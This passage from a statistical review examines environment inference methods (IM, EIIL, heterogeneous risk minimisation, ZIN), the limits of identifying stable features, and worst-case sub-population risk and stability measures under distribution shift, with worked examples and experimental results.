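Too many groups can also produce a gain when the inputs carry no information about the outcome. Suppose the outcome is pure noise and an analyst puts the observations into pairs. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the error is zero, and the objective counts all the variation within pairs as information from the inputs.

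The finite-sample bound from the previous section offers little protection here. It is useful only if the analyst limits how the data can be split, but the weight matrix lets every observation join any group. The bound also assumes independent observations and a K fixed in advance.

Liu and colleagues checked their algorithm on simulated data in which the same linear relationship held for everyone, and its estimate approached zero as the sample grew. But splitting the data by whether X and the noise have the same sign, as in the previous section, produces a positive gain at any sample size. Either the search had a restriction that the algorithm's description omits, or it stopped before finding such a split.

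In *Addressing patient heterogeneity in disease predictive model development*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead use a formal hypothesis test for subgroups. They model the outcome as a mixture of generalised linear models, a class that includes logistic regression, and derive how an EM-based test statistic behaves in large samples when there are no subgroups. This lets an analyst control how often the test finds subgroups that do not exist, as long as the mixture model is right.

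### Groups in real data

Liu and colleagues applied the IM algorithm to four real or partly real data sets. The first task was to predict crop yields in places that grow wheat or rice. The inputs were longitude, latitude and four summaries of the weather in 2018: average temperature, humidity, wind speed and rainy days. They did not include which crop each place grew. The models were small neural networks with K = 2. On a map, the two groups look much like the wheat and rice areas, except in places such as the Tibetan Plateau. The paper reports no rate of agreement and no map from another method, so it is unclear how much of this visual resemblance any geographical grouping would produce.

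Waterbirds is a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but a minority of images reverse this. With K = 2 and an image network, the algorithm found one group with mostly typical backgrounds and another with mostly reversed ones. The evidence is again visual, a display of 50 random images per class and group. The benchmark records every background, so a count of typical and reversed backgrounds in each group would have been possible.

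The Adult data come from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With K = 2, linear models produced two groups that differed mainly in capital gains. For people with high gains, the model relied mostly on those gains. For the others, it also used sex and marital status, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of discrimination. The data have no true groups to check these against. Capital gains were among the inputs, so a single nonlinear model might have captured the same difference.

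The medical example uses linear models to predict death among 6,882 Brazilian patients who tested positive for COVID-19 between February and May 2020. Liu and colleagues tried values of K, the number of groups, from 2 to 6 and chose 3, which gave the highest estimated heterogeneity. When K was larger, the groups collapsed to three. Among the patients who died, those in the first group were mostly over 70 and often had underlying diseases, while those in the second were around 60 and had fewer such diseases. Those in the third varied in age and had no underlying diseases, but had more vomiting and diarrhoea.

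They then fitted a logistic regression to each group and ranked the inputs by coefficient. Blood oxygen and diabetes ranked highest in the two older groups, and fever and cough ranked highest in the third. Vomiting and diarrhoea were also in the third group's top six, though neither was in the top six for the whole data set. Liu and colleagues cite other studies that link digestive symptoms to severe COVID-19, but those studies do not test whether the three groups are real.

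Such coefficients are hard to interpret because the grouping itself uses the outcome. Kidney disease ranks third in the last group, but the patients who died there had no underlying diseases, so its coefficient cannot reflect deaths among kidney patients in that group. It may be large and negative because the algorithm put kidney patients who survived in this group and those who died in others.

For the same reason, a doctor cannot use the three models directly. The weights describe patients whose outcomes are known, but the doctor is trying to predict a new patient's outcome. Someone would first need a rule that assigns patients to groups from their inputs, and that rule may recover only part of the gain.

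### Training on the groups

The groups can still help during training. Liu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated observations with five stable inputs, four irrelevant ones and one misleading one. The sign of a factor r determines whether the misleading input rises or falls with the outcome, and the size of r determines how closely. In the training data, r was 1.9 for 80% of observations and −1.9 for the rest. All the models were linear, with K = 2.

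The simplest remedy, called balancing, gives each group the same total weight when fitting a single final model. Environment inference, described below, is a competing method.

| Mean squared error | Majority (r = 1.9) | Minority (r = −1.9) | New data (r = −2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.255 | 0.740 | 0.738 |
| K-means groups, balanced | 0.231 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Environment inference | 0.164 | 1.428 | 1.431 |
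| IM groups, balanced | 0.403 | 0.423 | 0.416 |

With the IM groups, the misleading input's positive and negative relationships largely cancel, so the final model hardly uses it. The performance spread between majority and minority falls from 0.485 to 0.020. However, the majority's error rises, and in the original 80:20 mixture the balanced model has a higher average error, 0.407 compared with 0.352. The balanced model is better once the minority exceeds about 32% of the data.

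A second experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the model has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the resulting label in 85% of the 10,000 training images and in none of the test images. The pooled network reached 99.8% accuracy in training and 40.6% in the test. Balancing the IM groups raised test accuracy to 69.2%, and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every group, raised it to 72.7%. A network that used only the digits' shape would reach about 80%, because of the flipped labels.

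In both experiments, the relationship that differed most between the hidden groups was also the one that failed in the test. The algorithm searches for such differences, so both experiments favoured it.

### Environment inference and heterogeneous risk minimisation

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces the competing method, EIIL. Invariant learning needs environments to find features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same across them, and EIIL constructs those environments. It starts from a fixed reference model, usually the pooled one, and looks for the split under which that model is least invariant. It then trains a new model on the resulting environments.

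EIIL measures the lack of invariance by asking how much an environment's risk would change if all the reference model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. With squared error, this derivative is

2 E_e[f(X)(f(X) − Y)]

The derivative is zero if no small rescaling would improve the predictions in that environment. In case A with equally large environments, the pooled model predicts 0 for everyone, so the derivative is zero for every split and EIIL cannot tell the splits apart. The IM objective, by contrast, falls from 1.25 to 0.25 for the true split. If three quarters of the data come from the first environment, the pooled slope is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.5 in one environment and 1.5 in the other, so EIIL can use the difference.

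EIIL works best if the reference model relies entirely on the misleading feature. Creager and colleagues prove that, with binary labels and features, the most informative split then separates cases where the label matches that feature from cases where it does not. But putting every positive label in one environment and every negative label in the other violates invariance just as strongly. The IM algorithm's label term does not reward such a split.

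On Waterbirds, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. A method given the true combinations reached 84.6% on the worst one. Creager and colleagues also counted the combinations in each inferred environment and found that most of the images with the usual pairing of bird and background reversed were in the same environment.

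An experiment on Colored MNIST shows that EIIL's success depends on which feature the reference model uses. With 25% of labels flipped, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the reference model, trained on the pooled data, uses colour and EIIL learns to ignore it. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape is the better predictor. The reference model then uses shape, and EIIL fails on the test data while ordinary training does well.

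For a large data set of online comments, Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation, which in that case separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. Accuracy for the worst-off identity group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, they tuned all the methods on validation data with known groups, so the experiment still used some group labels.

A group of errors may mix a real sub-population with cases that nobody could predict. Seedat, Crabbé and colleagues try to separate the two with Data-IQ, which follows each example during training and sorts it by the model's confidence and by an estimate of the noise in its outcome. Data-IQ can flag patients with similar records but different outcomes. As with randomly flipped labels, it cannot show whether chance or an unrecorded attribute caused the difference.

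*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) alternates between two steps instead of using a fixed reference model. The first step fits a mixture of K models by EM, using only the features currently treated as unstable (all of them at the start), and uses the mixture to assign observations to groups. The second step fits a single predictor with a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, and penalises differences between groups in the gradient of the loss. These gradients are all zero if the same parameters are best in every group. Features with low weights are treated as unstable in the next round, which should make the groups more distinct.

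They also give a reason to split environments that already have labels. Suppose a model must distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. In each of two environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The photographer's signature is associated with cats in one environment and with dogs in the other. Comparing the environments shows that the signature is unreliable, but the background looks stable. Only a finer split, which separates the 10% of photographs with reversed backgrounds, would show that the background is unreliable too.

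| Method | What it optimises when forming groups |
|---|---|
| IM algorithm | The information that separate models gain from the inputs |
| EIIL | The lack of invariance of a fixed reference model |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | The likelihood of a mixture of models that use the unstable features |

*Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) and *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) also alternate between inferring environments and training a predictor, and both use neural networks. Creager and colleagues tried training both parts of EIIL together and found no benefit.

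### Why inputs and outcomes are not enough

All three methods in the table use only inputs and outcomes. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that such data cannot in general show which features are stable. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no inputs, which can stand for a digit's shape and its colour:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
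| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce these shares. In the first, shape determines the label, matching it 75% of the time in every environment. The label then determines colour, which matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label, matching it 85% of the time in every environment, while shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The stable feature is therefore shape in the first process and colour in the second. If the environments are equally large, both processes average out to the same table, so a method that uses only the table cannot determine which feature is stable.

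Lin and colleagues built a data set for each process and reversed the unstable feature in the test data. These are the test accuracies:

| | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL learns to ignore colour in both data sets, so it does well on the first and very badly on the second. The paper proves more generally that, for data from any process of this general kind, another process with different stable features produces the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. More data does not help identify the stable features, because even knowing that distribution exactly would leave both processes possible.

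Lin and colleagues did not test the IM algorithm, but their argument also applies to it. Given the data in the table, the algorithm's objective is the same whichever process produced them, so the groups it finds cannot show which feature to trust. It is therefore ambiguous whether the groups correspond to real environments and which features will remain reliable in new ones. The value of usable predictive heterogeneity is unambiguous because it depends only on the joint distribution.

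### Adding information about the environment

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, requires an additional variable Z for each observation, such as the date or location. It divides the data only according to Z, and it looks for the division with the largest value of

Σ_k [risk of the shared predictor in group k − risk of group k's own predictor]

Both predictors use the same features, and each risk is weighted by the group's share of the data, so the sum is the shared predictor's average regret. One part of the method searches for the division with the most regret, and another selects features that keep both this regret and the overall risk low.

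Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if two conditions hold. First, once the stable features are known, no division based on Z carries further information about the outcome. Second, for every unstable feature, some division based on Z changes its relationship with the outcome. Both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, the method may discard a stable feature, and if the second fails, it may keep an unstable one.

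The first condition rules out a Z that directly causes the outcome or results from it. It also rules out giving each observation its own freely chosen weight, as EIIL does, because such weights can encode the outcome. The IM algorithm's weight matrix can also be chosen freely for each observation. The condition is weaker than the restriction in the previous section, under which the split could carry no information about the outcome once all the inputs were known. It still allows the relationship between the outcome and the unstable inputs to differ between groups.

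In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built up to 1950 and tested them on houses built later, with the year of construction as Z. Mean squared error in the worst test period was 0.48 for ZIN, 0.57 for heterogeneous risk minimisation, 0.67 for the pooled model and 1.39 for EIIL. Giving EIIL the year as well did not help.

The choice of Z affected accuracy in another test, where the models classified land cover from satellite data and had to generalise to Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for the pooled model. Lin and colleagues say the result with climate was weaker because climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

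Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, reach a similar conclusion about systems that recommend products or places. They prove that records of users' choices alone cannot determine which preferences are stable and which depend on a hidden environment. Their method ties the environment's distribution to known facts about the user and restricts how the environment can change preferences. If these restrictions are correct and users differ enough, the environment-dependent part of their preferences can be recovered, up to relabelling and rescaling. In their tests on three data sets, the method ranked first on all twelve measures of performance under distribution shift.

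*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns whole trajectories of a system that changes over time to environments, even when the number of environments is unknown. Each trajectory contains many measurements from one environment, so it provides more evidence about which environment it came from than a single patient with a single outcome does.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) includes two tests that analysts could apply to other constructed environments. The first requires at least one input to share 0.05 nats or more of mutual information with the environment label. The second compares how much the environment reveals about the true outcome with how much it reveals about a prediction made from the inputs alone. A difference near zero suggests that the environment is related to the outcome only through the inputs. A split that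 separated randomly flipped labels from correct ones would fail the first test, because the inputs contain no information about which labels were flipped.

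## Worst-case performance over sub-populations of a given size

An analyst can bound how badly a fixed model performs on part of a population without first defining the groups. The analyst chooses a minimum size, such as a fifth of the data, and finds the highest average loss over any sub-population at least that large. This requires only one data set and no environment labels.

Labels that identify sub-populations are often missing. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tests a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, using data with no site or patient identifiers. On average, the system stayed within its 5% limit on unsafe suppressions. But the rate was 7.5% (16 of 213) when records had no usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) when all signals were present. The researchers could check this group only because the data showed which signals were available.

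### Definition and dual form

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the analyst choose a set of attributes Z, such as age and diagnosis. Write μ(Z) for the model's expected loss among people with attributes Z. A distribution Q of these attributes is a sub-population of size at least α if the whole population is a mixture of Q, with weight α or more, and some remainder. The worst-case sub-population risk is then:

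W_α = sup E_Q[μ(Z)] over all sub-populations Q of size at least α

Equivalently, no combination of attributes may be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in the data. With α = 0.2, the bound also covers a new hospital where no type of patient is more than five times as common as in the data, if the expected loss for each type stays the same.

Suppose a model's expected error rate is 5% for 80% of people, 20% for 15% and 50% for the other 5%, and Z identifies these groups. The mean is 9.5%. The worst fifth consists of the two groups with the higher rates, so its error rate is (0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 50)/0.2 = 27.5%. The worst tenth consists of everyone with the 50% rate and an equal number of people with the 20% rate, so its error rate is 35%.

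For continuous attributes there are infinitely many sub-populations, but a standard result reduces the search to a single number η:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }

The subscript plus sign means that negative values become zero. The best η is the (1 − α)-quantile of the expected losses. For the worst tenth (α = 0.1), η is 20%. Only the group that makes up 5% of the population has a higher expected loss, by 30 points, so the formula gives 20 + 0.05 × 30/0.1 = 35%.

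Financial analysts call this quantity conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Unlike a quantile, it reflects how bad those cases are. If the 5% group's error rate rose from 50% to 90%, the 0.9-quantile would stay at 20%, but the average over the worst tenth would rise from 35% to 55%.

### The curve as a measure of spread

Calculating the worst case for every size gives a curve:

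| Minimum size of sub-population | Worst-case error rate | Points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 14% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 18 |
| 10% | 35% | 25.5 |
| 5% | 50% | 40.5 |

A model with an error rate of 9.5% for everyone would have a flat curve, so the curve's height above the mean measures how much performance varies within one data set. An analyst can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest sub-population size, α*, at which the worst case is still acceptable. If the limit is 20%, α* is 30%, so every sub-population with at least 30% of the people meets the limit. For a model with a lower α*, the limit also holds for smaller groups.

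The curve depends on the attributes in Z. If the 15% group and the 5% group had the same attributes, everyone in both would have an expected error rate of 27.5%, and so would the worst tenth. Removing attributes never raises the curve, so a flat curve shows only that performance does not vary with the attributes included. In data on warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues found that prediction error varied significantly across combinations of age and race, but comparing groups by age alone or by race alone did not reveal this.

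A high worst-case risk, like any high raw error rate, may reflect cases that are hard to predict rather than a poor model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) identifies this as a difficulty in defining the worst case for patient groups.

### Estimation from one data set

Each person in the data has one realised loss, but the measure requires the expected loss among people with the same attributes. Li and colleagues estimate it from data that the model was not trained on:

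1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the rest, fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from Z.
3. Find the threshold that separates the highest share α of predicted losses from the others.
4. In the part set aside, apply the dual formula to the predicted losses. Then add the average difference between realised and predicted loss among people above the threshold.
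5. Repeat this for each part and average the results.

Step 4 corrects the estimate for errors in the loss model. If the predicted error rate in the worst fifth is 24% but the realised rate is 27.5%, the correction adds 3.5 points. The corrected estimate is therefore close to the average realised loss among the held-out people the loss model ranks worst.

If the loss model ranks people badly, the selected fifth is not the true worst fifth, and the estimate tends to be too low. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) similarly warn in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that a loss model may smooth over rare cases with high losses. A low estimate for a very small sub-population may therefore reflect a poor search.

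Li and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, their estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, even if the loss model improves more slowly. They argue that a similar estimator by Subbaswamy and colleagues lacks this property because it estimates η separately. This objection appears mistaken. The correct η minimises the dual formula, so a small error in η has no first-order effect on the result.

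Estimating worst-case performance takes more data for smaller sub-populations, whatever the method. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses CVaR to protect groups of users when the software around an AI agent changes. It proves that, in the worst case, estimating the tail takes about 1/α times as many observations as estimating the mean, where α is the sub-population's share of the whole. A 5% sub-population therefore takes about 20 times as many.

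### Why inputs define the sub-populations

A simpler method would rank people by realised loss and average the losses of the worst fraction α. In classification each person's realised loss is 0 or 1, so in the example the worst fifth would contain every error and have an error rate of 9.5/20 = 47.5%, instead of 27.5%. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest possible sensitivity in a group the same way, by assigning every missed case to that group.

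When the loss is 0 or 1, the worst case over realised losses depends only on the overall error rate and α, so it does not measure spread. It ranks models exactly as the average does, until it reaches 100%. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a broad class of limits on how far the data may be reweighted.

In the earlier example, where 20% of labels are randomly flipped, a model that predicts every original label correctly has an expected error rate of 20% for any input. The worst case over sub-populations defined by inputs is therefore 20% at every size. Ranking by realised loss would instead select the people with flipped labels and give an error rate of 100% in the worst fifth, even though a new hospital would not consist only of patients whose labels were wrong by chance.

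*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) illustrates the same point for a continuous outcome. X is negative for a 15% minority and positive for the majority. The outcome is |X|, plus noise if X is positive. A line through the origin with slope 1 has an average absolute error of 1 in the minority and 0.80 in the majority. The worst 15% of realised errors average about 1.89, but three quarters of them come from the majority, where the error is purely noise. When sub-populations are defined by X, the worst 15% has an expected error of about 1.16.

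*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) likewise distinguishes CVaR over realised losses from CVaR over expected losses, and calls only the latter a worst-case sub-population risk.

But defining sub-populations by inputs limits what the measure can detect. As before, random flips produce the same data as an unrecorded group in which the inputs have the opposite meaning. The worst-case error rate is 20% in both cases, but the model would always be wrong in a hospital that treated only that group. The measure therefore does not cover conditional shift. Duchi and colleagues extend it to allow for unmeasured factors, but the analyst must then assume a limit on how strongly those factors affect the expected loss.

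### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues compared four models that predict warfarin doses, using data on 4,788 patients and all the inputs as Z. Earlier work had found that a linear model predicted as well on average as more complicated ones. The linear model's worst-case curve also closely matched the others, down to sub-populations of 5%. However, all four models had squared errors at that size of as much as six times their average. The comparison supports using the linear model, but not relying on it for every patient.

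Their other test used satellite images with 62 categories of land use. Four neural networks had similar accuracy, 59 to 61%, on images taken up to 2013. Li and colleagues calculated the worst case from those images, using each image's location, year, cloud cover and other recorded information. They then looked at images from 2016 to 2018. The table shows average log loss, where lower is better:

| Model | Up to 2013 | 2016–2018 | Africa, 2016–2018 |
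|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The network trained by invariant risk minimisation had the best average loss on the older images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the best worst-case curve and went on to do best on the later images, especially in Africa. This is encouraging for the worst-case curve, but it is one comparison of four models. CLIP had also been trained on 400 million captioned images, far more than the other networks, and researchers already knew that it performed well under distribution shift.

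### The smallest harmful shift

Choosing α means deciding in advance how far the population might shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, consider it easier to choose a tolerable loss. They define a model's stability as the smallest shift that raises its expected loss to that level. This is similar to α*, but they measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If each group's share changes from p to q, the divergence is the sum of q log(q/p) over all groups.

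The smallest shift multiplies each person's weight by a factor proportional to e^(λR), where R is the person's expected loss and λ is just large enough to reach the threshold. For a threshold of 20% in the three-group example, λ is 4.6. The table compares the result with the worst sub-population of 30%, which also has an error rate of 20%:

| Group's error rate | Original share | Share in the worst 30% | Share after the smallest KL shift |
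|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 33% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 27% |

The fixed-size sub-population cannot make any group more than 3.3 times as common. KL divergence has no such limit, so the smallest KL shift, 0.29 nats, makes the worst group 5.3 times as common and changes the others less. If the analyst used realised errors instead, a shift of only 0.05 nats would raise the overall rate from 9.5% to 20%, and the model would look much less stable.

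It is hard to judge intuitively whether 0.29 nats is a large shift. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) convert the divergence to a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating e^(−KL), which gives 0.75 for the example. Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. They designed the scale to measure how easily a statistical finding, such as a positive effect, could change sign. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but they base this cut-off on experience and say it should depend on the shifts one expects.

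High thresholds are also harder to assess. Namkoong and colleagues prove that when losses have long tails, the estimate improves more slowly with added data once the threshold is high enough. No estimator can avoid this, because a higher threshold makes the answer depend more on losses that are rare in the sample.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow a second kind of change. Besides reweighting people, the shift may alter their inputs, as measurement errors would, while their outcomes stay the same. The total cost of a shift is the average over people of:

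θ₁ × weight × squared distance moved + θ₂ × cost of the change in weight

Stability is the lowest total cost of changing the data enough to raise the model's loss to the threshold. If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, and if θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can change. In an example with 200 points, reweighting alone put most of the extra weight on a few points near the decision boundary. Changing the inputs alone moved many points a long way. Allowing both produced moderate changes of each kind.

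They also compared neural networks that predict income from census data on 2,000 Californians. A network trained on deliberately altered inputs was more stable against altered inputs, and one trained to emphasise high losses was more stable against reweighting. Both were more stable than an ordinarily trained network. This is mainly a check that the measure works as intended, since each training method targets the kind of change it resisted best. The reweighting also applies to individual realised losses, so label noise can still make a model look fragile.

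### Restricting which variables may shift

The worst-case sub-population may be one that would never occur in practice. For example, the worst fifth could consist almost entirely of 90-year-olds with one rare diagnosis. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore let the analyst fix the distribution of some variables and allow others to shift. Their method finds the worst sub-population in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data.

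Suppose that, in the three-group example, 40% of people are over 65, including everyone in the groups with error rates of 20% and 50%. If the sub-population must keep the same age mix, the analyst takes the worst fifth of each age group. The error rate is 38.75% in the worst fifth of older people and 5% among younger people. The combined rate is 0.4 × 38.75 + 0.6 × 5 = 18.5%, compared with 27.5% without the restriction.

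Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this method to a sepsis model trained on emergency department records. They fixed demographics and disease status but let the ordering of a laboratory test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the original hospital and 23% at a second hospital in the same network. The second rate matched that of the worst-case sub-population containing 39% of the original hospital's patients, and the model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that sub-population. But the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the sub-population size, so the prediction relied on data from the new site.

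The restriction also made the result easier to use. As the worst sub-populations got smaller, the correlation between having sepsis and receiving the test fell. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the rate of test orders reduced accuracy only slightly.

Fixing a variable assumes that its distribution will stay the same in future environments. If the age mix changes, the 18.5% in the example is no longer an upper limit. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use a small textbook data set to show how much such an assumption can matter. On their scale, the estimated slope of a line scores 0.465 if the whole distribution may shift, and 0 if only the distribution of X may shift. A score of 0 means that no such shift can reverse the slope's sign.

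### People absent from the data

Reweighting cannot represent types of people who are absent from the data, because their share is zero and remains zero under any weight. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that emergency department records cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that those records never contain. Namkoong and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because KL divergence is infinite for any shift that adds a type of person missing from the data.

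Blanchet and colleagues' method can create new inputs by changing existing ones, but each altered record keeps its original outcome. If a hospital's records include no children, the method could change an adult's age to six, but the outcome would still be the adult's. Estimating the model's error rate for children would require records of real children.

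## When stability in known environments carries over to new ones

Data from several environments provide evidence about stability that an analyst cannot get by reweighting one data set. If part of a model behaves the same way at five hospitals, it may do so at a sixth. When the hospitals are exchangeable, this is ordinary inference from a sample. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume something about how the new environment relates to the observed ones.

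*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the inference fails completely. In every seen environment, images labelled 0 have a red background and images labelled 1 have a blue one, but in the unseen environments the colours are swapped. Nothing varies between the seen environments, and a model that uses colour makes no errors in them but gets every image wrong in the unseen ones. The training data don't determine whether the task is to recognise digits or colours. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, without assumptions about how the environments are related, a predictor can be perfect on its training data and arbitrary elsewhere.

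### Feature variation and informativeness

Ye and colleagues state the missing assumption in terms of features, which are numbers that a model computes from its inputs. Let ρ be a distance between two distributions. For a feature φ and a set of environments, they define:

Variation(φ) = largest ρ[P_e(φ | y), P_e′(φ | y)] over all labels y and all pairs of environments e and e′

Informativeness(φ) = average over pairs of labels y and y′ of the smallest ρ[P_e(φ | y), P_e(φ | y′)] in any environment e

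Variation compares the same label across environments, while informativeness compares different labels within the same environment. A common choice for ρ is total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between two probability densities. For a yes-or-no feature, it is the difference between two percentages.

Suppose the feature is fever. At one hospital, 70% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it have a fever. At another, the figures are 80% and 15%. The gap between hospitals is 0.10 for patients with the disease and 0.05 for those without it, and the variation is the larger of these, 0.10. The gap between patients with and without the disease is 0.60 at the first hospital and 0.65 at the second, and the informativeness is the smaller of these, 0.60.

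### The expansion function

If only 50% of patients with the disease have a fever at a third hospital, the variation of this feature over all three is 0.30. An expansion function s limits how much such growth is possible. It never decreases, s(x) is at least x, and s(x) approaches 0 as x approaches 0. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if there is an expansion function s and a threshold δ such that every feature with informativeness of at least δ in the seen environments satisfies:

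variation over all environments ≤ s(variation over seen environments)

In the fever example, s(0.10) would have to be at least 0.30. If all environments have the same distribution, s(x) = x is enough. Adding more unseen environments can only raise the function.

The main restriction is that s(x) must approach 0, so an informative feature that barely varies across the seen environments must also barely vary across the others. Background colour violates this requirement because its variation is 0 across the seen environments and 1 across all environments.

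However, the definition makes every problem learnable, including the one with swapped colours, if the threshold δ is above 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so no feature qualifies. Learnability is meaningful only if δ is low enough to include the features that the model uses.

### Bounds on the gap between seen and unseen risk

The bounds concern this quantity:

Gap = worst risk over all environments − worst risk over seen environments

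Ye and colleagues assume that the loss lies between 0 and some maximum C, and that all labels are equally common in every environment. They also need a measure of variation for the whole model, because checking its features one at a time can miss variation in their combinations. Suppose that, among patients with the same label, two features each follow a standard normal distribution at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0.9 at one and −0.9 at the other. Neither feature varies on its own, yet their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.9 at one hospital and 0.1 at the other, which gives a variation of 0.61. (The paper's own example does not show this, because one of its features changes sign between environments once the label is fixed, so that feature's own variation is close to 1.) They therefore define the model's variation V as the largest variation of any weighted combination of its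 features, with weights whose squares sum to 1.

If the model's final layer is linear, and the loss is a sum of separate losses for its outputs, then:

Gap ≤ constant × s(V)

For other final layers, the bound is weaker:

Gap ≤ constant × s(V)^[α²/(α + d)²]

Here d is the number of features, and α describes how thin the tails of their distributions are and how smooth their densities are. The proof of the general bound has four steps:

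1. Labels are equally common everywhere, so any difference in risk between two environments comes from the distribution of the features given the label. The difference is at most C times the total absolute difference between the two joint densities.
2. Variation covers one weighted combination at a time, which is like viewing the joint distribution from one direction. By the definition of learnability, no such view differs between environments by more than s(V).
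3. The views from all directions together determine the joint distribution, much as X-ray images from many angles determine a CT scan. Fourier transforms turn the limit on each view into a limit on the joint densities.
4. This reconstruction becomes less precise as the number of features grows, and it leaves out the tails, which the conditions on α control. Balancing the two errors produces the exponent, which is less than 1.

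With a linear final layer, each output is already a single view of the features, so the proof does not need the reconstruction.

The exponent can be close to 0 for neural networks. ResNet-50, the image network in the paper's experiments, has 2,048 features before its final layer. If α were 100, the exponent would be about 0.002, and an s(V) of 0.01 would become 0.99. Ye and colleagues point out that α can be much larger than d for normal distributions, which brings the exponent close to 1. But the constant also depends on α and on the size of the features' high moments, so an exponent closer to 1 may come with a much larger constant.

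Both bounds also require learnability with δ set to the informativeness of the model's least informative combination of features, which is a demanding condition. If the labels' distributions in some environment differ only in their means, a model with at least as many features as labels always has a combination that carries no information about the label there. Then δ is 0, and the expansion function has to cover every feature, including uninformative ones.

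Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any reasonably behaved expansion function, they construct a learnable problem where the classifier with the lowest worst risk in the seen environments has a gap of at least a constant times s(V). So no general theorem could guarantee a much smaller gap, though the gap in a particular problem may still be far smaller. The upper bounds use total variation distance, while the lower bound uses a symmetric form of KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence is typically proportional to the square of total variation distance, so the same value of V means different things in the two results. This qualifies Ye and colleagues' claim that the bounds together control the error from both sides.

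None of the bounds covers sampling error, and they limit only the gap, not the risk itself.

### Two million features from Office-Home

To test whether expansion functions exist in practice, Ye and colleagues used Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. They trained thousands of ResNet-50 models with more than five algorithms, which gave them about 2 million features. For each feature, they plotted its variation across the seen styles against its variation across all four, including the held-out style.

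They found no expansion function when they included every feature. Some uninformative features barely varied between the seen styles but varied a lot once the held-out style was added. When they kept only features with informativeness above 0.15, they found a suitable expansion function, and its curve became flatter as they raised the threshold.

This supports the idea that informative, stable features tend to stay stable, at least when image style changes. It does not establish that the bounds apply to these models. Office-Home has 65 categories, far fewer than the network's 2,048 features, so the least informative combination of features may well fall below 0.15. The curve's existence was also judged from a plot, and any finite set of features with nonzero variation in the seen environments lies under some expansion function that rises steeply enough near zero.

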